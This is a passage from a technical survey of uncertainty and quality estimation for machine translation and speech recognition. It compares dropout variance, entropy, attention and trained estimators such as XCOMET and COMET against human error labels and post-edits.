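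To see how common this is, Yang and colleagues had translators mark the errors directly in 7,000 English-German and 7,000 English-Chinese translations that already had labels from post-editing. The share of words labelled wrong fell from 28% to 10% for German and from 54% to 17% for Chinese, partly because the translators were told to ignore synonyms and punctuation. The two kinds of label also differ when a clause is badly wrong. People tend to mark all of it, while the program labels a word or two as correct because they match the correction.

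When a translation omits a word, the output has no word to mark as wrong. The post-editing labels therefore also cover the gaps between words. In these labels, 4.6% of the gaps in the German translations and 8.0% in the Chinese ones are marked. The translators marked fewer than 1% of the gaps, because they tended to treat an omission as part of the error around it. Scores for output tokens don't cover gaps, which is one reason to trace uncertainty back to the input words instead.

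An early mistake also changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) explains that each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it, so it does not include doubt about whether those earlier tokens were right. Suppose a speaker mentions Los Angeles and the model writes "San" with a probability of 0.3. It may then give "Francisco" a probability of 0.98, even though that token is also wrong.

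Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this effect in chat models from 2023, using responses in which people had marked the invented passages. Entropy detected the first token of a passage with an area under the ROC curve of nearly 0.8, but every score they tried was only slightly better than chance on later tokens. The typical passage was six to eight tokens long, so most of the wrong tokens were hard to distinguish from correct ones. RAUQ, the attention score that carries each token's confidence forward to the next, is one attempt to deal with this.

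### Ten internal scores on three models

The broadest test of internal scores on single words is *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, by Sarti, Zouhar, Nissim and Bisazza. It covers 12 translation directions and three models:

- **mBART-50**, an encoder-decoder translator with 680 million parameters, translated Wikipedia text from English into six languages. Professional translators corrected the results, giving one corrected version of each translation.
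- **NLLB**, a newer encoder-decoder translator with 3.3 billion parameters, translated social media posts and biomedical abstracts into Italian and Dutch. Six professionals per language corrected the same translations.
- **Aya23**, a decoder-only language model from 2024 with 35 billion parameters, translated texts from that year's translation competition, in which annotators marked the errors directly.

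The researchers ran each model on its own translations with forced decoding and computed ten scores for every token. They counted a token as wrong if an editor had changed or an annotator had marked at least one of its characters.

Four of the scores come from the output probabilities: the surprisal (the negative log-probability of the token), the entropy, and the mean and variance of the surprisal over ten dropout passes. Three more use the "logit lens", which applies the model's output layer to the hidden state of an earlier layer to get a prediction from that depth. They measure the token's surprisal at that layer, the distance between that layer's prediction and the final one, and the first layer at which the final prediction ranks highest. Two scores are the mean and maximum attention entropy, combining attention to the source with attention to the translation so far. The last, BLOOD,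 uses gradients to measure how smoothly one layer's output turns into the next.

For comparison, the researchers tested two sizes of XCOMET, a metric trained on errors that people had marked. It labels each token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. They also made a graded version by adding up the probabilities that XCOMET gives to the three kinds of error. The table shows average precision, with a range where the two sizes of XCOMET differ:

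| Score | mBART-50 | Aya23 | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mean surprisal under dropout | 0.43 | – | 0.24 |
| Variance of surprisal under dropout | 0.47 | – | 0.26 |
| Surprisal at the best layer | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Distance to final prediction, best layer | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Depth of final prediction | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
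| Mean attention entropy | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Maximum attention entropy | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| BLOOD | 0.34 | – | 0.17 |
| XCOMET labels | 0.42–0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22–0.23 |
| XCOMET with its own confidence | 0.54–0.56 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.32–0.33 |
| Another human editor | – | – | 0.28 |

Variance under dropout was the best internal score on both encoder-decoder models. Entropy did best on Aya23, which has no dropout layers. On Czech-Ukrainian, entropy scored 0.20, above the graded XCOMET's 0.18 and 0.19. Attention entropy was barely better than random for every model.

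XCOMET's ordinary labels appear no better than surprisal when judged by average precision, but this metric puts yes-or-no labels at a disadvantage. It measures how well words are ranked from most to least doubtful, and yes-or-no labels leave thousands of words tied. On Italian translations by mBART-50, an editor had changed 51 to 60% of the tokens that XCOMET flagged, but XCOMET flagged only 26 to 32% of all the changed tokens. With graded confidence, a user can lower the threshold to find more of them.

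The kind of label matters too. Editors change words for style as well as meaning, whereas XCOMET learned from marked errors. On Aya23, where people had marked the errors, XCOMET's labels had an F1 of 0.19 to 0.20, compared with 0.16 for entropy. On the corrected mBART-50 translations, their F1 was 0.41 to 0.45, below the 0.54 of dropout variance and even below the 0.50 that comes from flagging every single word. (Flagging everything does well when a third of all words count as wrong. The thresholds for the graded scores were also the best ones for the test data, so those F1 values are optimistic.)

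The internal scores are still imprecise tools for an editor. At its best threshold on the Italian mBART-50 data, dropout variance had a precision of 34% and an F1 of 0.46. That implies a recall of about 70%, with roughly half the text highlighted.

### Why variance might work better on words

The success of dropout variance is surprising because in 2020 it did worse than plain log-probability for whole sentences on all six language pairs. Nobody has established the reason for the difference, but a few explanations seem plausible.

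Averaging could hide a single unstable word, because the sentence score is the variance of the average log-probability and one word hardly affects it. Suppose one token's log-probability in a 20-token sentence has a variance of 1 while the others never change. The variance of the average is then 1/400, or 0.0025. It is also 0.0025 if all 20 tokens fluctuate independently with a variance of 0.05 each. The token scores easily distinguish the two cases.

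Variance may also be better at ignoring valid alternatives. Suppose the model gives "begin" a probability of 0.5 in every dropout pass because "start" is equally good, and gives a mistranslated noun 0.9 in half of the passes and 0.3 in the other half. The surprisal of "begin" is always 0.69, so its variance is zero. The noun's mean surprisal is 0.65, slightly below that of "begin", but its variance is 0.30. A word that always gets a middling probability may often be one of several good choices, whereas a sentence that always gets a low probability is more likely to be bad.

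The contrast may also be partly due to the experiments, since the 2020 study used smaller models and compared its scores with ratings, not edits. The advantage on words is modest. On mBART-50, average precision was 0.47 with ten dropout passes and 0.46 with entropy from a single pass.

### Six editors, six sets of errors

The NLLB translations show how much the labels depend on who edits. One English question was why people "jump through extra hoops to install Google Maps". NLLB translated the idiom literally, as having to make one more jump (*devono fare un salto in più*). One editor replaced the jump with an extra step, another used an Italian idiom about somersaults, and a third rewrote most of the sentence to ask why iPhone users go to such trouble. Dropout variance was highest on the first half of *salto* ("jump"), at 0.59, followed by *devono* ("have to") at 0.41. It was zero on the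 second half of *salto*, since "to" is easy to predict after "sal".

Across all the Italian translations, the most cautious editor changed 6% of the tokens and the most active one 22%. For Dutch, the range was 7 to 34%. When the labels come from only one editor, the choice of editor can reverse the ranking of two methods. Judged by the first Italian editor, the larger XCOMET was better at finding errors than dropout variance, with an F1 of 0.27 against 0.21. Judged by the fifth, it was worse, at 0.32 against 0.40. Part of this reversal reflects how much each editor tended to change, because the threshold for dropout variance was adjusted to each editor while XCOMET's labels stayed the same.

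Dropout variance itself was more consistent. It was the best or joint-best internal score whichever of the twelve editors supplied the labels.

To use all the labels at once, the researchers counted how many editors had changed each token and correlated the counts with the scores. Dropout variance was higher for tokens that more editors had changed. As the researchers added editors to the count, all the correlations increased, but the correlation for dropout variance increased faster than those for the other strong scores and overtook the one for XCOMET's ordinary labels. Any useful score should correlate better with a count from six editors than with one editor's decision, because the count is less noisy. The steeper increase for dropout variance suggests that the tokens on which the model is unstable tend to be ones that many editors object to, rather than matters of one person's taste.

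With a single editor's labels, the 95% confidence intervals of the better scores largely overlapped, so their ranking could easily change with another editor's labels. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* therefore recommends collecting several sets of labels.

Comparing the editors with each other also gives a sense of how well a score could do. When the researchers treated each editor's changes as predictions of the other editors' changes, the average F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.37 for the graded XCOMET and 0.34 for dropout variance. XCOMET had a higher average precision than the average editor, 0.33 to 0.28, but an editor's changes are yes-or-no labels, so ties lower their average precision, just as they do for XCOMET's own labels.

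In the 2025 competition, Lavie and colleagues found that newer trained systems still fell well short of human performance at marking errors, and that their results varied greatly between languages. Most translations had two sets of human annotations, so one annotator could serve as a benchmark. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe Google's entry, which has a language model write out each error with some surrounding words to show which occurrence of a repeated word is wrong. They report that it was competitive with XCOMET.

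### Do the marks help editors?

The corrections to NLLB's translations came from a larger experiment, *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025). In its main stage, 24 professionals edited the same texts. Some saw no highlights, and the others saw highlights based on dropout variance, XCOMET or the changes that at least two of three earlier editors had made.

The team tested the highlights fairly by comparing them with edits from people who hadn't seen any highlights. In the table, recall is the share of edited text that the highlights covered.

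| Highlights | Recall, Italian | Recall, Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Dropout variance | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| XCOMET | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Earlier editors | 0.55 | 0.40 |

No type of highlight made editing consistently faster, but highlights did affect how much text editors changed. Italian editors with highlights changed more than twice as much as those without, while Dutch editors with highlights changed about a third less. Most editors said that even the highlights based on human edits were not useful, and several called highlights "more of an eye distraction".

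The team had also planted 13 serious errors in the translations, for example by negating a statement or altering a number. Only dropout variance highlighted all of them in both languages, and editors with highlights of any kind corrected 16 to 20% more of them than editors without. The perfect result probably overstates how well dropout variance would do in practice. A model's real errors are words it selected over the alternatives, but NLLB did not generate the planted errors, so they may have been unusually easy to detect with a score based on its own probabilities.

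### Asking a model about each word

Language models can also be prompted to rate their own output. Marashian and colleagues compared five ways of asking Aya23 and Llama 3 70B how certain they were about their translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. One prompt asked for a list of doubtful passages. The other four asked about one word or one token at a time, and the model answered with either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The prompts did not mention that the translation was the model's own, in case this biased its judgement.

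The error labels again came from the 2024 competition. For each language, the team used 100 translations to set the thresholds and 534 to test them. These are averages over the five languages:

| Method | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama 3 | Calibration error, Aya23 | Calibration error, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy, normalised | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
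| List of doubtful passages | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Label for each token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The stated ratings averaged between 0.10 and 0.17, similar to the internal scores, and no method was best for both models. Labels for whole words gave the best result with Llama 3 and the worst with Aya23. Even 0.17 is low for practical use, though the outputs contain few wrong words.

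Labels were better calibrated than numbers in every comparison. The models made little use of the finer scale that numbers allow. All their numbers were multiples of 0.1, and 97% of Aya23's numbers for words were multiples of 0.2.

Normalised entropy was the best calibrated. But only about one token in twenty was wrong, so a constant score of 0.95 would also be well calibrated.

The highest average correlation between a stated rating and an internal score was 0.17, between Llama 3's numeric ratings of words and its entropy, and some of the token ratings had slightly negative correlations. The word ratings also marked punctuation as wrong too often and nouns too rarely. The low correlations could mean that the two kinds of score find different errors and would work well together, but they could also mean that both scores are mostly noise.

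### Cleaner labels in speech recognition

Aligning a transcript with the speaker's words gives much more trustworthy labels than post-editing does, because writing "ship" for "sheep" is an error regardless of an editor's taste. Malinin and Gales used such labels to test their speech ensembles on single tokens.

Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, used these labels to train a small network that corrects the token probabilities. Their starting point is that the best output from beam search can contain a token that was not the most probable at its position, such as "a" in "a fish sleeps". A token at rank r can never have a probability above 1/r (0.5 for the second rank), because at least r − 1 other tokens are as probable. These lower-ranked tokens therefore look doubtful even when they are correct.

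The network receives eight numbers for each token: its score, its rank, the summed scores of all the tokens before it, the summed scores of all those after it, and the four highest scores at its position. If "a fish sleeps" were a transcript, with log-probabilities as scores, the first four would be:

| | a | fish | sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.916 | −0.105 | −0.357 |
| Rank | 2 | 1 | 1 |
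| Sum before | 0 | −0.916 | −1.021 |
| Sum after | −0.462 | −0.357 | 0 |

The network has about 600 parameters, making it over a hundred times smaller than most of the competing trained models. A version for whole words uses the word's summed score, the worst rank among its tokens, the sums before and after it, and the number of tokens in the word.

Jia and Van hamme tested it on an encoder-decoder recogniser trained on audiobooks. Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, served as unfamiliar speech, on which the recogniser got 45.8% of words wrong. "Largest gap" is the biggest difference between confidence and accuracy in any bin, and each cell gives the softmax result first and the new method's second:

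| Test | Calibration error | Largest gap | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, tokens | 1.75% → 0.30% | 20.0% → 4.5% | 0.919 → 0.923 |
| Audiobooks, words | 1.67% → 0.35% | 17.9% → 8.2% | 0.931 → 0.899 |
| Common Voice, tokens | 16.0% → 9.5% | 34.8% → 19.6% | 0.853 → 0.866 |
| Common Voice, words | 23.8% → 18.6% | 47.2% → 32.8% | 0.792 → 0.778 |

The network improved calibration everywhere, but it was hardly better than softmax at telling wrong tokens from right ones, and slightly worse for words. Huo and colleagues had found much the same when they corrected Whisper's confidence. The word version probably does worse because it lacks the four highest scores. When Jia and Van hamme removed these from the token version, its area under the curve fell from 0.923 to 0.898.

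Removing the rank barely changed that area, which fell to 0.921, although the largest gap rose from 4.5% to 5.5%. The four highest scores may already contain most of the same information, since comparing a token's score with them gives its rank if it is among the top four.

Training the network on speech like the test data made a much larger difference. After Jia and Van hamme retrained it on 20,000 Common Voice recordings, leaving the recogniser unchanged, its word-level calibration error on Common Voice fell to 2.3% and the area under the curve rose to 0.891.

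All the inputs come from beam search, so the same method could run on a translation model. The limit on lower-ranked tokens matters there too, because a good synonym often ranks second. But the network would need training labels, and labels from a single reference would teach it to treat good synonyms as errors.

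## Trained estimators that combine the signals

The small network that Jia and Van hamme trained on beam-search scores is one example of a general method. Developers run a model on some inputs, compute several scores for each output, and judge each output by asking people or comparing it with a reference. They then train a second model to predict the judgement from the scores. For a new output, the second model's prediction is the confidence score.

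*New Confidence Measures for Statistical Machine Translation* (2009) defines the ideal score for a sentence as the probability that the translation is correct, given the source and the translation. Because this is hard to estimate, researchers had mostly used scores that were merely supposed to rise with it. A trained estimator aims at the probability itself. Here is an invented one with two features, the average log-probability s and the number u of source words missing from the training data:

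confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = 3 + 4s − u

A translation with s = −0.5 and no unknown words has z = 1 and a confidence of 0.73. With two unknown words, z is −1 and the confidence is 0.27. If the formula used only s, it would change the scale of the scores but not their order. The formula needs another feature, such as the number of unknown words, to rank a bad translation below a good one with the same log-probability.

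A translation model's probabilities need reordering because it can give wrong words higher probabilities than right ones. For *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation* (2022), people labelled every word in 200 Chinese-English translations, counting only definite mistakes as wrong. The model had given high probabilities to 35.8% of the wrong words and low probabilities to 24.9% of the right words.

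A trained estimator needs a set of labelled outputs, and how well it works depends on the kinds of text and judgement in that set. For example, when Dinh and Niehues tested COMETKiwi on biomedical text, it performed worse than scores that use no ratings.

### Three sources of doubt in semantic parsing

Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018), in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, built such an estimator for a recurrent encoder-decoder model that turns English into programs. They grouped its features by the reason a parse might be wrong:

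| Source of doubt | Features |
|---|---|
| Model | Variance of the output's probability over 30 passes with dropout, or with random noise added to the hidden states; log-probability; lowest token probability |
| Training data | Probability of the input under a language model trained on the parser's data; number of unknown words |
| Input | Variance of the probabilities of the ten best candidates; entropy of the output distribution |

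The last group is for ambiguous requests, such as "the flight is at 9 o'clock", which could mean morning or evening. The names can mislead, because what Dong and colleagues call data uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, and Malinin and Gales would count that as knowledge uncertainty.

The features go into a gradient tree boosting model, which sums the outputs of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Dong and colleagues trained this model to predict the F1 score between the parser's predicted program and the correct one. They used examples the parser had not seen, because a parser is unusually accurate and confident on its own training data.

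They used two data sets. IFTTT contains about 77,000 training examples of small automation programs with descriptions such as "turn android phone to full volume at 7am monday to friday". It is noisy, so a program earns credit for the parts it gets right, and the parser's F1 was 50.1%. DJANGO pairs 16,000 lines of Python with English descriptions. There only an exact match counts, and the parser got 53.7% right. The table gives the Spearman correlation between confidence and F1:

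| Confidence score | IFTTT | DJANGO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the output | 0.477 | 0.694 |
| All features | 0.625 | 0.793 |
| Without model features | 0.595 | 0.759 |
| Without training-data features | 0.610 | 0.787 |
| Without input features | 0.608 | 0.785 |

Removing the model features reduces performance most, but only by about 0.03. This probably understates their value, because the features overlap heavily. On IFTTT, the variance under dropout had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the top candidates, a feature that remains when the model features are removed. The training-data features may have looked weak because most test examples resembled the training data.

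Most of the improvement seems to come from perturbing the model rather than from combining features. Dropout alone reached 0.59 on IFTTT, and noise alone reached 0.78 on DJANGO. (These figures come from a separate analysis in which plain probability also did somewhat better, at 0.52 and 0.73, so the comparison is rough.)

Variance was a poor confidence score for whole translations in 2020, perhaps because translation differs from parsing. A request usually has one correct program, so a parser can give every token in that program a probability near one, which dropout barely changes. The tokens of a good translation often have much lower probabilities, which dropout can change more.

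### Tracing doubt back to the input

A system that is uncertain about its parse could ask the user a question, but it must first identify which words to ask about. Dong and colleagues take the variance of each output token's probability under dropout, assign it to the token's unit in the output layer, and pass it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to the size of their contributions.

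Suppose a unit holds 0.4 and has two inputs, a value of 2 with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1 with a weight of −3. The contributions have sizes 1 and 3, so the inputs receive 0.1 and 0.3. The rule ignores the unit's constant term and its nonlinear function. Finally, it adds up the shares that reach each input word and rescales the totals to sum to one.

Nobody knows in advance which words ought to cause doubt, so Dong and colleagues made a substitute answer key. They added noise to one input word at a time and measured how much the probability of the output varied. They then compared the top words in this key with the top words from their method, and with those from a simpler method that distributes the variance according to attention:

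| Method | IFTTT, top 2 | IFTTT, top 4 | DJANGO, top 2 | DJANGO, top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.525 | 0.737 | 0.637 | 0.684 |
| Passing variance back | 0.608 | 0.791 | 0.770 | 0.788 |

The backward pass is clearly better, though short inputs produce some overlap by chance. In an eight-word request, four random words would match half of the key on average. The key also comes from the parser's sensitivity to noise, so the experiment shows that one quick pass approximates a slow procedure, but not that users would find the highlighted words helpful.

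### Regression on a translator's own signals

For translation, the 2020 quality-estimation competition made a similar test possible, because the organisers released the translation models along with the rated translations. In *BERGAMOT-LATTE Submissions for the WMT20 Quality Estimation Shared Task* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020), the team behind the 2020 data set used the same tree-boosting method on three groups of features. There were three features from token probabilities, four from dropout, and 96 or 192 attention entropies, depending on the size of the model. The training set had 8,000 rated translations per language pair. These are correlations with human ratings:

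| Language pair | Best score without training | Probability | Dropout | Attention | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian-English | 0.693 | 0.670 | 0.751 | 0.722 | 0.793 |
| Estonian-English | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.669 | 0.519 | 0.678 |
| Nepali-English | 0.600 | 0.568 | 0.638 | 0.583 | 0.657 |
| Sinhala-English | 0.513 | 0.508 | 0.548 | 0.455 | 0.556 |
| English-Chinese | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.352 | 0.353 | 0.427 |
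| English-German | 0.259 | 0.189 | 0.206 | 0.382 | 0.464 |

Training on all the features helped for every language pair. English-German gained the most, almost entirely from attention, although average attention entropy had been almost useless for that pair. But a regression on only the four dropout features did worse for English-German than one of the four, the mean log-probability, did without training. Evidently, the trees can learn little from the ratings when nearly all the translations are good.

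When Fomicheva and colleagues cut the regression's training data in steps from 8,000 ratings to a tenth of that, results stayed stable on every language pair except English-German. A single regression trained on four language pairs did almost as well as four separate ones, so the relation between these signals and quality seems fairly similar across languages.

The correlation averaged 0.60 over the six pairs. Two estimators that take only the source and the translation as input reached 0.59 and 0.67. The first was built on BERT and the second on XLM-R, a larger multilingual language model.

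### What the signals add to a pretrained estimator

An estimator pretrained on a large amount of text in many languages may already capture most of the information in a translation model's probabilities. The fair test is to train the same estimator with and without the translation model's internal features. Moura, Vera and colleagues (2020) did this in *IST-Unbabel Participation in the WMT20 Quality Estimation Shared Task*, using seven features from token probabilities and dropout. They first compressed XLM-R's representation of the sentence pair to about a fifth of its size, then attached the seven features.

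In *Beyond Glass-Box Features*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021) tried a wider range of signals. Besides using probabilities and dropout, they measured how closely the source resembled the translation model's training data. They also altered the source by deleting words, inserting gaps and letting a language model fill them, and measured how much the translation changed. Their features also included the language model's probabilities for the words it filled in.

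The most useful addition was different for almost every language pair:

| Language pair | Feature that improved the estimator most |
|---|---|
| Sinhala-English | Language model's probabilities when filling gaps in the source |
| Nepali-English | Similarity of dropout translations to the ordinary one |
| Estonian-English | Similarity of translations of altered sources to the ordinary one |
| Romanian-English | Similarity of translations of altered sources to one another |
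| English-German | Similarity of dropout translations to one another |
| English-Chinese | Language model's probabilities when filling gaps in the source |

Token probabilities under dropout, used alone, correlated best with human ratings on five of the six language pairs, but they were never the best feature to add to XLM-R. Wang and colleagues explain that XLM-R may already capture the information in a strong feature, while a weaker one can add new information.

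The ranking is also rather unstable. On Romanian-English, all the variants scored between 0.884 and 0.896 on the development data. On English-German, adding one language-model feature lowered the correlation from 0.44 to 0.13, which looks more like a failed training run than an effect of the feature. Developers would do better to test the features on their own translator than to copy this ranking.

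Members of the same group then built QEMind, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *QEMind*, entered in the 2021 competition. A combination of several versions came first on average in its multilingual task. The table shows the correlation with human ratings without and with the features for all three studies:

| Language pair | Moura and colleagues | *Beyond Glass-Box Features* | QEMind |
|---|---|---|---|
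| Romanian-English | 0.879 → 0.884 | 0.881 → 0.899 | 0.901 → 0.904 |
| Estonian-English | 0.750 → 0.761 | 0.739 → 0.802 | 0.803 → 0.816 |
| Nepali-English | 0.771 → 0.780 | 0.764 → 0.798 | 0.796 → 0.813 |
| Sinhala-English | 0.652 → 0.660 | 0.621 → 0.668 | 0.678 → 0.684 |
| English-Chinese | 0.526 → 0.546 | 0.472 → 0.524 | 0.476 → 0.509 |
| English-German | 0.479 → 0.526 | 0.377 → 0.509 | 0.511 → 0.575 |

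The features helped every time, but the gains in the middle column look too large. They are measured against a rerun of TransQuest, the winner of the 2020 competition, restricted to a single training run. This rerun scores 0.377 on the English-German test set, while the QEMind paper lists 0.467 for TransQuest's best single model on the same set. Measured from the higher figures, the average gain over the six language pairs shrinks from 0.058 to 0.023, which is close to the averages in the other two columns, 0.017 and 0.023.

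A reasonable estimate of the average benefit is therefore about 0.02, with more for English-German and very little for Romanian-English. This may be slightly too high, since Moura and colleagues report results on validation data and the QEMind team used the 2020 test sets to choose its settings. Moura and colleagues suggest that internal signals are most useful when the ratings vary little. An estimator that uses only the text has trouble ranking translations that all look good, and the translation model's uncertainty may then help to separate them.

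### When most translations are already good

A service that publishes some translations without review needs a yes-or-no decision on each one rather than a ranking. In *Data Troubles in Sentence Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, Chelba, Kazawa and colleagues (2020) tried to predict which translations were perfect. They sampled sentences from web pages that Chrome users had sent to Google Translate and used a strong encoder-decoder model trained on about two billion sentence pairs.

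The first trouble was deciding how many translations were good. Bilingual non-experts and professional translators labelled the same sentences, following the same instructions:

| Language pair | Perfect, according to non-experts | Perfect, according to professionals |
|---|---|---|
| English-German | 97.8% | 56.7% |
| English-Spanish | 89.4% | 60.6% |
| English-French | 89.4% | 43.9% |
| English-Romanian | 61.1% | 26.1% |

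If the non-experts are right about German, a service that requires 95% of its published translations to be perfect could publish them all, and a confidence score would hardly be worth having. But publishing everything would be reckless if the professionals are right.

The labels are also unreliable because translation errors are rare. From disagreements among non-expert annotators, Chelba and colleagues estimate that each one mislabels about 9% of the Spanish sentences. Since 89% of the sentences are good, most of these mistakes are good translations labelled as flawed. In 1,000 sentences, a single annotator would wrongly reject about 83 of the 894 good translations and correctly reject about 96 of the 106 flawed ones, so nearly half of the "flawed" labels would be wrong. By the same calculation, more than four in five would be wrong for German. Each of the 12,000 training sentences had only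 one label, to save money. Label smoothing reduced the effect of the labelling errors and improved the results considerably.

The estimator for English-Spanish used the translator's hidden states, token probabilities and entropies. Chelba and colleagues fixed the share of accepted translations that had to be good and measured how many of the good ones the estimator accepted. Each cell gives the result on development data and then on test data:

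| Features | Non-experts' labels, 95% of accepted translations good | Professionals' labels, 90% good |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability alone | 0.06, 0.42 | 0.01, 0.08 |
| Hidden states and token scores | 0.50, 0.57 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| With dropout added | 0.59, 0.43 | 0.27, 0.26 |
| With dropout and a source language model | 0.40, 0.43 | 0.26, 0.29 |

Chelba and colleagues conclude that dropout did not help with the non-experts' labels and might help slightly with the professionals'. The large differences between development and test data make any finer comparison doubtful. The non-experts considered about 136 of the 1,200 test sentences flawed. At the best setting, the estimator accepted about 640 translations, including 32 flawed ones. It reduced the error rate from 11% to 5% by holding back almost half of the output. A few flawed sentences on either side of the threshold could change the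 result noticeably.

With the professionals' labels, the same calculation gives about 200 accepted translations out of 1,200. Chelba and colleagues recommend choosing annotators whose standards match those of the eventual users.

### Uncertainty about the estimator

Dropout and ensembles can also measure the uncertainty of the trained estimator itself, which is easy to confuse with the translator's uncertainty. To do this, developers perturb or retrain the estimator and leave the translator unchanged. *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Quality Estimation Shared Task* (Zerva, Van Stigt and colleagues, 2021) lists the estimator's uncertainty separately from the translator's internal features.

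In *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021) added confidence intervals to COMET, which normally gives each translation a single score. They ran it 100 times with dropout, or trained five copies, and took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval is μ ± 1.96σ. Because σ depended heavily on settings such as the dropout rate, they replaced σ² with ασ² + β, choosing α and β so that intervals on held-out data contained the human rating as often as their confidence level implied.

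One example is the sentence "She said, 'That's not going to work.'" A Russian translation meaning roughly "that's not willing to work" had a standardised human rating of −0.82, but COMET scored it 0.59. The dropout version scored it 0.15, with an interval from −0.92 to 1.22 that included the human rating. For a correct translation, the dropout version gave a score of 1.02, with a narrower interval from 0.67 to 1.37.

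A wide interval from COMET means that slightly different versions of COMET give the translation different scores. It doesn't measure the translation model's uncertainty, because COMET doesn't use that model's probabilities and would give the same interval if a person had written the sentence. If the translation model mistranslates *kapenta* as "candle" with high probability, a good estimator can still give the translation a low score with a narrow interval. The model may also translate an idiom correctly with high probability, while an estimator trained on few such idioms returns a wide interval. It therefore makes sense to correct a translation when its score is low, but to have someone else judge it when the interval is wide.

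Further evidence comes from a comparison in which Glushkova and colleagues used COMET to score the same English-German translations with either one randomly picked reference per translation or three. The average variance of the scores was 0.83 with one reference and 0.70 with three.

The intervals are only moderately informative. On expert error annotations, the correlation between the dropout version's σ and the size of its error was 0.41 for English-German and 0.31 for Chinese-English. For ensembles, it was 0.34 and 0.26. An interval of fixed width had a calibration error of 0.094 for English-German, compared with 0.024 for dropout.

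The spread can also help find serious errors. If a rating below −0.5 is unacceptable, the bad Russian translation, with a mean of 0.15 and a σ of 0.55, has a 12% chance of being unacceptable. A translation with a lower mean of 0 but a σ of 0.1 has almost no chance. When Glushkova and colleagues ranked English-German translations by this risk, they found more of the worst 2% than when they ranked them by COMET's ordinary score, except when they checked only a very small number of translations.

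### Internal signals in recent competitions

Few entries in the main competitions still use the translator's internal signals. Lavie and colleagues classify the 2025 entries by method, with categories such as word overlap, fine-tuned encoders, and fine-tuned or prompted language models, but none for estimators that use the translator's probabilities, dropout or attention. The language models that ranked whole systems best do not use these signals, and neither do the older metrics that did best on single segments. Juraska and colleagues describe Google's MetricX-25 as a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3, an open language model.

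The design of the competition explains much of this. In 2020, all the translations in a language pair came from one model, which participants could run themselves. In 2025, they came from about 20 systems per pair, so an estimator had to work from the text alone. The absence of internal features therefore doesn't show that they stopped helping. But the gains in 2020 and 2021 were over estimators built on XLM-R, and an estimator built on a much larger language model may gain less from these features.

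The 2026 competition kept to text but returned to the question that Chelba and colleagues had asked. According to WMT (2026), the annual conference that runs it, a new task asks participants to label each translation as error-free or not, to find those that can be published without human intervention. Entries are scored by Matthews correlation, which gives no credit for labelling every translation error-free, even when nearly all of them are.
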